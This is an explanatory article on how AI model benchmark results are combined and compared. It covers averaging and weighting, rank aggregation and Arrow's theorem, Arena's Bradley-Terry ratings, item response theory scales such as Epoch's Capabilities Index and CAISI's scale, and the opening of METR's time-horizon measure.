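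GPQA-Diamond can help to place a small or new model, but it can hardly separate the leaders because it is close to saturated. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro scores about 90%. Otherwise it would be a natural choice to stand for overall capability, since it has the largest weight in Burnham's first component, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method picked it first in all four lists of the most informative benchmarks.

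Neither developer should have had a special opportunity to train for the benchmark, so a held-out one is preferable. Even when a benchmark meets all these conditions, its ranking covers only the abilities that the other benchmarks test. Epoch sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". A benchmark could agree perfectly with all of them and still not show which model is better at negotiating a contract.

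## Combining scores by averages, rankings and votes

When two models are too close for one benchmark to separate, testers run several benchmarks and combine the results. They can average the scores, combine the rankings from each benchmark, or ask people to vote on the models' answers. Different methods can produce different winners from the same data.

CAISI fitted a statistical model to its results and found Claude Opus 4.6 well ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro overall. But simple arithmetic on its nine benchmarks shows how much the comparison depends on the way the scores are combined.

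| Domain | Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Weight if domains count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 46% | 32% | 32% | 20% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 79% | 74% | 73% | 10% |
| | PortBench | 60% | 44% | 41% | 10% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 72% | 74% | 74% | 10% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 91% | 90% | 87% | 10% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 63% | 46% | no score | 20% |
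| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92% | 97% | 90% | 6.7% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 95% | 96% | 93% | 6.7% |
| | SMT 2025 | 94% | 96% | 92% | 6.7% |

Opus 4.6's nine scores add up to 692 and V4 Pro's to 649, so their plain averages are 76.9 and 72.1. A plain average gives mathematics three times as much weight as hacking, only because the suite has three mathematics benchmarks. To weight the domains equally, a tester first averages the scores within each domain and then averages the five results:

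- Opus 4.6: (46 + 69.5 + 81.5 + 63 + 93.7) / 5 = 70.7
- V4 Pro: (32 + 59 + 82 + 46 + 96.3) / 5 = 63.1

This increases Opus 4.6's lead from 4.8 points to 7.7. Opus 4.6 beats V4 Pro by five wins to four, but counting wins ignores the margins, which average 10.6 points in Opus 4.6's wins and 2.5 in V4 Pro's.

### Choosing benchmarks and weights

Without CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro leads the plain average by 87.8 (527/6) to 87.2 (523/6). That lead is small enough to be chance, but it would still put V4 Pro first in a table. Of the 84 ways to leave out three of the nine benchmarks, this is the only one that changes the winner, and leaving out one or two never does.

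Opus 4.6 would therefore still lead under almost any arbitrary choice of benchmarks, but not under one made to favour V4 Pro. CAISI names the same three as examples of benchmarks that DeepSeek's report doesn't feature and on which V4 Pro does worse. This doesn't show that DeepSeek hid bad results, since DeepSeek couldn't have run PortBench, which is private, and CAISI developed the hacking benchmark itself.

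A tester can check the weights in a similar way, by working out how far they would have to move to change the winner. Opus 4.6 averages 65.0 across the four domains other than mathematics, and V4 Pro averages 54.8. If those four domains keep equal weights, V4 Pro draws level only when mathematics makes up about 79% of the total weight. Few buyers want a model almost entirely for mathematics, so disagreement over the exact weights doesn't matter much here.

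Saturated benchmarks make the gap look smaller. Both models score at least 90% on GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics benchmarks, so those four can add little to the difference between the averages. On the other five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 leads by an average of 64 to 54, about twice its lead on all nine.

However, dropping the saturated benchmarks also removes three of V4 Pro's four wins and the whole mathematics domain. V4 Pro may be clearly better at mathematics, with the benchmarks too easy to show it. On OTIS-AIME-2025, it gets 3% of the problems wrong and Opus 4.6 gets 8% wrong, but an average treats this five-point gap the same as a rise from 46% to 51% on the hacking challenges. It's better to replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one from the same domain than to drop it.

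### Missing scores

GPT-5.4 mini has no score on ARC-AGI-2 because CAISI had technical problems with the run. On the eight benchmarks for which both models have scores, V4 Pro averages 75.4 and GPT-5.4 mini averages 72.8. Averaging all of each model's scores puts GPT-5.4 mini ahead, because including ARC-AGI-2, a hard benchmark, lowers V4 Pro's average to 72.1.

Counting the missing score as zero would be unfair in the other direction, as it would lower GPT-5.4 mini's average to 64.7. A tester can instead calculate what missing score would change the order. GPT-5.4 mini would need more than 67% on ARC-AGI-2 to overtake V4 Pro, and even Opus 4.6 scores only 63%, so V4 Pro is very probably ahead on this suite.

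The same check works for estimated scores. V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking challenges is an estimate from part of the set, but V4 Pro would have to score 75% for its plain average to match Opus 4.6's. That is higher than the 71% scored by GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a widely quoted weighted average. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories. The table compares its weights with those of version 4.3, from September 2026.

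| Test | What the model has to do | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | office projects spanning several weeks | 15% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | workflows across business apps | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 10% | 5% |
| GDPval-AA | tasks from 44 occupations | 10% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to open-source code | – | 15% |
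| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | command-line work | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific work at the command line | – | 15% |
| CritPt | physics research problems | 10% | 10% (harder second version) |
| AA-Omniscience | recalling facts without making them up | 15% | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard academic questions | 10% | 10% (a set called HLE-Diamond) |
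| AA-LCR | reasoning over long texts | 5% | – |

A total can hide large differences between categories. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 but scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science.

A reader can see where a lead comes from by multiplying the difference on each test by that test's weight. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 59.1% and Sol 39.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10% and so adds 1.9 points to Astra's lead. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how readily it gives false answers, was 51%, against 92% for Sol, which adds another two points at a weight of 5%. These two results account for about four of the six points, so a user who already checks every fact and never uses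 the command line should expect a smaller improvement.

AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. Elo ratings come from chess and depend on who beats whom. Judges compare pairs of submissions for their analysis and presentation, and Artificial Analysis combines the results with scores for whether the work meets set criteria. It uses a panel of AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges to reduce any bias towards a judge's own family of models.

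To include the rating in the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Astra's rating is about 90 points higher than Sol's, which is 4.5% of 2,000. At a weight of 15%, that lead adds 0.7 points to Astra's index score. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add almost 1.4 points. A test's effect on the index therefore depends on how its scores are scaled as well as on its published weight.

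### Scores from different versions

Artificial Analysis changed the index twice in the week after Astra's release. Willison quotes the index's launch-day figures. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report from TRT Haber, tracks Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 across the changes.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 | about 51 |
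| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 47 |

Astra's score fell from 61 to 53 between two versions of the index, but the versions use different tests, so the fall can't be used to tell whether Astra got worse. Adding a fixed number doesn't convert scores between versions either, since Astra fell by 8 points, Fable 5.1 by 13 and Sol by 14. Astra went from level with Sol to six points ahead, and from five points behind Fable 5.1 to level with it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives Astra 57 on version 5.

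Mixing scores from different versions of an index can make a model's progress look like decline. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 44 in June, on version 4.1 of its index, and gave an August update of the model 36 on version 4.3. A reader comparing two models should use scores from the same version.

There are good reasons to change the tests. In version 4.2 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond as saturated and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%. Version 4.3 raised that share to 45%. Artificial Analysis said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through major launches, but models were now improving too quickly to wait for version 5.

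The changes helped Astra relative to Fable 5.1, but that doesn't mean Artificial Analysis intended this. It had been working on parts of version 5 for months. However, it made the changes after publishing both models' scores, whereas CAISI committed to its suite in advance. Publishing every model's score on both versions would let readers see how much of a change in rank came from the new tests.

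### Treating benchmarks as voters

Averaging scores means assuming that a point on one benchmark is worth as much as a point on another. Testers can avoid this assumption by using only the order of the models on each benchmark. Each benchmark's ranking is then like a voter's ballot, and social choice theory, the study of methods for making collective decisions, describes what can go wrong when the rankings are combined.

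One common method is to average each model's ranks across benchmarks. When only Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro are ranked, Opus 4.6 comes first on five benchmarks and second on four, for an average rank of 1.44. V4 Pro's average rank is 1.56, so Opus 4.6 is ahead.

Suppose a company releases a small mathematics model. It scores 94% on OTIS-AIME-2025 and 95% on SMT 2025, between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on both, and comes last on the other seven benchmarks. Opus 4.6 drops from second to third on those two benchmarks, which worsens its average rank to 1.67. V4 Pro's ranks don't change, so its average stays at 1.56 and it moves ahead of Opus 4.6. The new model comes last overall, with an average rank of 2.78, but adding it reverses the order of the other two.

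In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found real cases of this in results from HELM, a framework for evaluating language models. They used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and ranked models by accuracy, response time and length of answer. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third out of 15 models and GPT-3.5 was fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

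Majority voting avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 beats V4 Pro on five benchmarks to four, whichever other models are in the table. But majorities can go round in a circle, as they did in formal logic:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. No ranking of the models can match all three of these majority results.

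The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting method can avoid every problem of this kind. Suppose a method must turn any possible set of rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent ranking. It should also meet two conditions:

- If every voter prefers A to B, the final ranking puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two, so a third candidate can't change it.

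The theorem, as stated in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), is that only a dictatorship meets both conditions. For AI models, a dictatorship means ranking them by one benchmark alone.

Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings, so it doesn't cover averages of scores. In the example with the mathematics model, the plain averages of Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro stay at 76.9 and 72.1 whichever other models are added to the table. But a plain average treats points on different benchmarks as worth the same. Adding a model can still change other models' scores on an index that includes Elo ratings, because those ratings depend on the other models. Artificial Analysis guards against this by freezing each model's AA-Briefcase rating in the index when it adds the model.

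Arrow's theorem also covers every possible set of rankings, while real benchmarks produce only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues looked for cases in which the models can be lined up, for example from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. Majority voting produces no circles in these cases. The models could be lined up this way for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked, or about 41%.

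Circles and reversals are probably less common among capability benchmarks than in these results, because models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on others, whereas accuracy and speed often conflict. But Gordienko and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhang and Hardt that treats tasks as voters and finds a trade-off between diversity and stability. A suite of very different tasks covers more abilities, but adding a model can more easily change its rankings.

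*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applies several voting rules to benchmarks and concludes that there is no universal answer to how benchmarks should rank models. It also questions whether it is realistic to require that a third model never affect the order of two others. But someone choosing between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro has little reason to change their mind because of a third model they don't plan to use. A leaderboard that averages ranks should therefore also publish the direct result for each pair of models.

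### Rankings by people's votes

On Arena, the leaderboard previously called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, users write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous answers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) credits this method with drawing on a wide range of real prompts.

No user compares all the models, so Arena has to infer a ranking from many separate pairs. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single rating and assumes that the difference between two ratings determines how often people prefer one model to the other. On the usual Elo scale, if model A's rating is d points higher than model B's, the probability that A wins a vote is

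1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. A 20-point lead in rating over model B means that model A wins about 53% of votes between them, and a 100-point lead means 64%. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the ratings imply that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared them directly. A single rating for each model can't represent people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

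The ratings measure which answers people prefer, and these aren't always the correct ones. Someone who asks a question without knowing the answer may be unable to spot a mistake. On an easy question, both models may be right, leaving the user to choose by tone, length or layout. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models may become overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on Arena. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers may care a lot about these preferences, but they are weaker evidence of how well a model can debug software over several hours.

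The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which reported Meta's private testing before Llama 4, argues that Arena broke this assumption by letting some companies publish only their best variant's result. It names Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In its simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. In its experiments on Arena, a developer could gain an advantage by submitting several variants, even identical ones.

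Most of a gain as large as 100 points would probably come from real differences in how much people like the variants, unless each variant received very few votes. After 1,000 votes against similarly rated opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of ten identical variants would be rated about 17 points too high on average by luck alone.

A company that releases the variant people like best improves its product in a way users will notice, but it also gains an unfair advantage on the leaderboard if its competitors can't test as many variants. That variant also may not be the most capable. Votes after release should gradually correct a rating that was too high by luck, but they won't remove an advantage that comes from matching voters' tastes.

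## Placing models that took different tests on one scale

Arena can rate two models that voters have never compared directly, because voters have compared both with some of the same other models. Evaluators can link benchmarks in a similar way if some models have taken more than one of them. They often need to, since testers choose different benchmarks and hardly anyone runs old benchmarks on new models.

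Suppose model A scores 90% on exam X and model B scores 80% on exam Y. Model C took both and scored 80% on X but only 50% on Y, so Y is harder. C's odds of answering a question correctly are 4 to 1 on X and 1 to 1 on Y, so switching from Y to X multiplies the odds by four. B's odds of 4 to 1 on Y would become 16 to 1 on X, or 94%, which puts B ahead of A. Adding C's 30-point difference to B's score instead would give B 110% on X, which is impossible.

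This conclusion depends entirely on C. If C had seen some of X's questions in training, Y would look harder relative to X than it is, and B would be rated too highly. If dozens of models had taken both exams, one model having seen some of the questions would matter much less.

Item response theory (IRT), the method CAISI borrowed from school examinations, does this for many test-takers and questions at once. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the chance of a correct answer. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the simplest version is practically the same formula as Elo, with the questions as opponents. Ability is a latent capability, so testers have to estimate it from scores.

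### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number, using scores from 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It treats a whole benchmark roughly as IRT treats a question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. If the questions are about equally hard, a small increase in capability lets a model answer many more of them, so the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallower slope.

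Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, the first version of the abstract puzzles:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

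To get from a score p back to a capability, one can rearrange the formula:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose one model scores 59% on WeirdML and another scores 72% on ARC-AGI. The first model's estimated capability is 145.4 + 0.364/0.08 = 149.9, and the second's is 145.4 + 0.944/0.21 = 149.9. Their raw scores differ by 13 points, but on this evidence the models are equally capable.

A five-point error in the WeirdML score would move the first model by about 2.6 ECI points, while the same error in the ARC-AGI score would move the second by only about 1.2. A steep benchmark therefore measures more precisely near its difficulty, but it loses this advantage for much stronger models. Between ECI 160 and 165, the expected ARC-AGI score rises only from about 95% to 98%, while the expected WeirdML score rises from about 76% to 83%.

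### How Epoch fits the index

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates them all together from the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fitting process started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted the values to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values.

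Test scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. The predictions stay the same if someone adds 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubles them all and halves the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated capability was 1.81 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

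Epoch now rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. One old unit equals about 24 ECI points, and GPT-4's old score of 1.60 converts to 125.0. GPT-4 is at 125.7 in a later Epoch list, so the new scale and later data barely changed its relative position. Because the zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't mean that it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

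On average, the formula explained 71% of the variance in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. That is a good fit for such a simple formula, but it isn't an independent test because the capability estimates used those same scores. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, funded the paper and employed two of its five authors. Epoch says the index itself is an independent product, and its code is public.

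Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best estimate. Epoch reports the average of these values and a 90% interval. The Bayesian model also accounts for some benchmarks being noisier than others, and it assumes that scores vary less near 0% and 100%. For example, if a benchmark's scores typically vary by ten points around an expected score of 50%, they vary by six points around an expected score of 90%.

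To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after Epoch normalises them. Scores outside that range are weak evidence of how capable a model is. On ARC-AGI, the difference between 99% and 99.9% would correspond to 11 ECI points, but a few faulty puzzles could easily account for it.

The intervals matter when models are close. In data from Epoch AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 has an ECI of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and OpenAI's o3 has 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Although the intervals overlap, there is about a 92% chance that o3 is more capable if the two errors are independent and roughly normal. A better method is to count how often o3 is ahead in the 4,000 or so plausible sets of values that the Bayesian fit produces. This accounts for errors that affect both scores, such as a wrong estimate of a benchmark's difficulty.

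Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch rescales every set of values to put them at exactly 130 and 150, not because it has measured them perfectly. The other models' intervals describe their positions relative to these two.

### CAISI's version

CAISI's overall scores, such as the 800 it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, also come from IRT. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). Apart from the missing slope, this is Epoch's formula, but CAISI applies it to different data:

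| | Epoch's index | CAISI's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Average score on each benchmark | Result on each task |
| Estimated from the data, besides capability | A difficulty and a slope for each benchmark | A difficulty for each task |
| Weights | No fixed weight for each domain | Five domains count equally, as do the benchmarks within each |
| Test conditions | Epoch's own runs, plus outside scores from varying setups | CAISI controls harnesses and token budgets |
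| Scale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150 | 400 points mean ten times the odds |
| Published interval | 90% | 95% |

GPT-5.5 scores 1260 on CAISI's scale and V4 Pro scores 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance, and if V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 61% chance. Each score has a margin of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true odds ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

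This ratio doesn't apply to the percentages on a whole benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scores 81% and V4 Pro scores 74%, so the ratio of their odds is only 1.5. The ratio shrinks because tasks vary in difficulty. For example, both models might solve a quarter of a benchmark's tasks every time and never solve another quarter. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance on each remaining task and GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance, they score 50% and about 72% overall, and the ratio of their odds falls from 14 to about 2.5. Faulty tasks that reject correct solutions also reduce the ratio, because they behave like impossible tasks.

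CAISI's simpler formula makes gaps easier to interpret, because a 400-point gap multiplies the odds of success by ten on every task. On Epoch's scale, a ten-point gap multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML but by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. But CAISI has to assume that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well, and faulty tasks and multiple-choice questions that weak models can guess separate them less well. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance", but it gives no figures for that performance. It also describes the method only for tasks that a model gets right or wrong, and doesn't explain how it handles the partial credit on PortBench.

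CAISI can handle missing results, such as V4 Pro's on some of the hacking challenges, because it works with individual tasks. Once IRT has estimated V4 Pro's capability and the difficulty of each challenge, a tester can calculate V4 Pro's chance of solving each challenge it didn't attempt. The overall scale can also include GPT-5.4 mini, which has no score on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.4 mini scores 749 ± 46 on the overall scale, 51 points below V4 Pro. If the errors are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 54 points, so V4 Pro's lead narrowly misses the usual 95% standard.

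Question-level data can also reduce the number of questions needed to test a model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied IRT to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and could predict a model's performance from 1–3% of the questions.

Ho and colleagues used benchmark averages because many testers don't publish results for individual questions. They acknowledge that if someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves and enters both, the benchmark gets about twice the weight, even though the questions and answers are the same. They also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. CAISI's equal weights limit both problems, although CAISI still has to decide what counts as a domain.

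### One capability or several

Both scales assume that a single number can describe a model, but models with nearly the same number can differ widely on a particular test. In Epoch AI's list, Claude Opus 4.1 with no thinking budget, o3-mini at medium effort and an April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash all have an ECI of about 138.6. On the OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics exam, they score 40%, 64% and 73%. The exam scores are therefore a better guide than the index for choosing a model for mathematics.

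Ho and colleagues found that some of these deviations vary by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images. This pattern resembles the "Claudiness" that Burnham found using principal components in much the same data.

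A simple remedy is to publish a separate index for each domain. Epoch AI does this for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, on the same scale as the general ECI. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. However, Epoch requires only two benchmarks per domain, so one unusual benchmark can have a large effect on a model's score.

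CAISI also fits a separate scale for hacking, on which GLM-5.2 is close to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On CAISI's overall scale, GLM-5.2 is about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

A more ambitious approach is multidimensional IRT, which estimates several capabilities for each model and how much each benchmark depends on each one. With two capabilities, the formula becomes

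expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ − D)))

On a benchmark that depends on both, a model can make up for a low C₁ with a high C₂.

In summer 2026, researchers fitted a version with four capabilities, partly to put people on the same scales as models. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA-type questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale can't fit both. The researchers named each capability after the benchmarks that depended on it most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

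The four-capability version predicted left-out scores much better than a single number. But the data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-takers and benchmarks, and repeated fits produced different sets of capabilities. The fits agreed only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that a human expert is at least as good as an average person at every skill and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones. Recent models had no scores on most of the old question-answering benchmarks, so their positions on the question-answering dimension came mainly from these assumptions.

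Scores on four capabilities describe two models more usefully than a single score does, but they don't determine which is better overall when each model leads on some of them. To rank them, the evaluator has to weight the capabilities, which raises the same problem as weighting benchmarks in an average.

### Weak links and selective scores

IRT can adjust for differences in difficulty between benchmarks, but it can't separate the effect of a better model from that of a better harness. Ho and colleagues combined Epoch's own runs, which used consistent setups, with outside scores that often used a different harness for each model. When a model had several scores on the same benchmark, they kept the highest, so a model that many people have tested has more chances at a lucky or well-engineered result than one with a single score.

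The links between old and new benchmarks can also be weak. The Epoch AI list includes results on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, which is easy, the OTIS Mock AIME, which is harder, and FrontierMath. No model in the list has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so with these three benchmarks alone, the two can be linked only through the OTIS exam. Five models have scores on both GSM8K and the OTIS exam, but none scores above 7% on the OTIS exam. Such low scores are weak evidence of how much harder that exam is. The full index includes other benchmarks that help connect old and new models, but comparisons between models released several years apart still depend on a chain of links, each of which adds error.

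The Stanford AIMS Lab calls these gaps "missing-by-design" because they aren't random. Which models have taken a test depends partly on how old the models are, and newer models tend to be more capable.

Ho and colleagues expect the difficulty of new benchmarks to be somewhat overestimated, because most models do badly on them at first. When all the scores are close to zero, the estimated difficulty depends on tiny differences between them. Suppose models at ECI 140 and 145 score 1% and 3% on a new benchmark. The formula gives the benchmark a difficulty of about 161. If the stronger model had scored 2% instead, the estimate would be about 173, so a difference of one percentage point, perhaps a single question, moves it by 12 ECI points. The first model to score 50% on the benchmark could therefore receive too high an ECI score until other strong models have taken it.

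Faults in a benchmark cause a different distortion. The basic formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model will score 100%, but a perfect mathematician might have scored only 58% on the original version of FrontierMath. The formula would place that mathematician's capability only slightly above the benchmark's difficulty, since a model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%.

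IRT partly solves the problem of selective reporting. Unlike a plain average, it accounts for difficulty, so a developer gains nothing by leaving out a benchmark that is hard for every model. But a developer can still gain by leaving out benchmarks on which its own model does unusually badly. Suppose a model has four mathematics scores that each correspond to an ECI of 155 and four agent scores that each correspond to 145. If all eight carry similar weight, the model's overall ECI is about 150, but it rises to about 155 if the developer publishes only the mathematics scores.

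Epoch AI reduces this risk by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model does well. This doesn't help if a developer has trained its model specifically for the benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models are behind proprietary ones.

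Refitting an index without some of its benchmarks shows how much it depends on them. Anthropic did this for its own version, the Anthropic ECI, which it introduced in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and used the spread of results for its error bars. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

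Anthropic's index uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the two sets of data. Anthropic therefore warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, even though the name, the method and most of the models are the same. Readers need to know whose index an ECI in a system card comes from before comparing it with scores on Epoch's website.

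### Whether a point always means the same thing

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to ECI.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that the scale is linear in any meaningful sense. It mainly argues that the size of each gap comes from the S-shaped curve in the formula, which Epoch chose by convention, and that other curves can fit the scores just as well.

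For example, if three models score 50%, 72% and 95% on the same benchmark, Epoch's logistic curve makes the gap between the second and third 2.1 times the gap between the first and second. A curve based on the normal distribution, which has a very similar shape, makes it 1.8 times. The order stays the same and the change is modest, which is consistent with the essay's claim that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. But we can't tell from the three scores which ratio is right.

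Defenders of IRT can reply that the one-parameter version has a natural unit, because a fixed number of points on CAISI's scale always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. According to the essay, this is true for benchmarks that meet the assumption of equal discrimination, but the unit measures success at answering benchmark questions. A model with 1,000 times the odds of beating a rival on a coding benchmark isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at coding. One could also drop the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, but then the data would only support ranking the models, not measuring the gaps between them.

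Another objection is that people design benchmarks around the models of the day. From 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were releasing models trained to reason. According to the essay, these benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, on average. The "general capability" that the index measures may have shifted towards what the new models did best, which would make progress look faster than it was. The evidence for this is "far from conclusive", according to the essay. Schools face a related problem when they link tests for different ages to measure how much children learn. Depending on the linking method, differences between pupils can appear to grow or shrink as they get older.

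The index can still rank two models of similar age, because a ranking doesn't need equal units. Converting the ECI values back into expected scores is a safer way to describe the size of a gap. A ten-point lead on the index has no obvious meaning, but a reader can judge the difference between 25% and 72% on ARC-AGI, or between 39% and 59% on WeirdML. A claim that one gap is twice as large as another needs stronger support, and the evaluator should at least check that it holds with a different curve and with some benchmarks left out.

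## Measuring how long a task a model can do on its own

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR estimates a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. Unlike the ECI, the time horizon has a familiar unit, hours of human work, but that familiarity also makes it easy to misread.

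### From tasks to a horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks of different lengths. The original suite had 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with results that software can check. A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

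Next, METR pays skilled people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (√(1 × 4)), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

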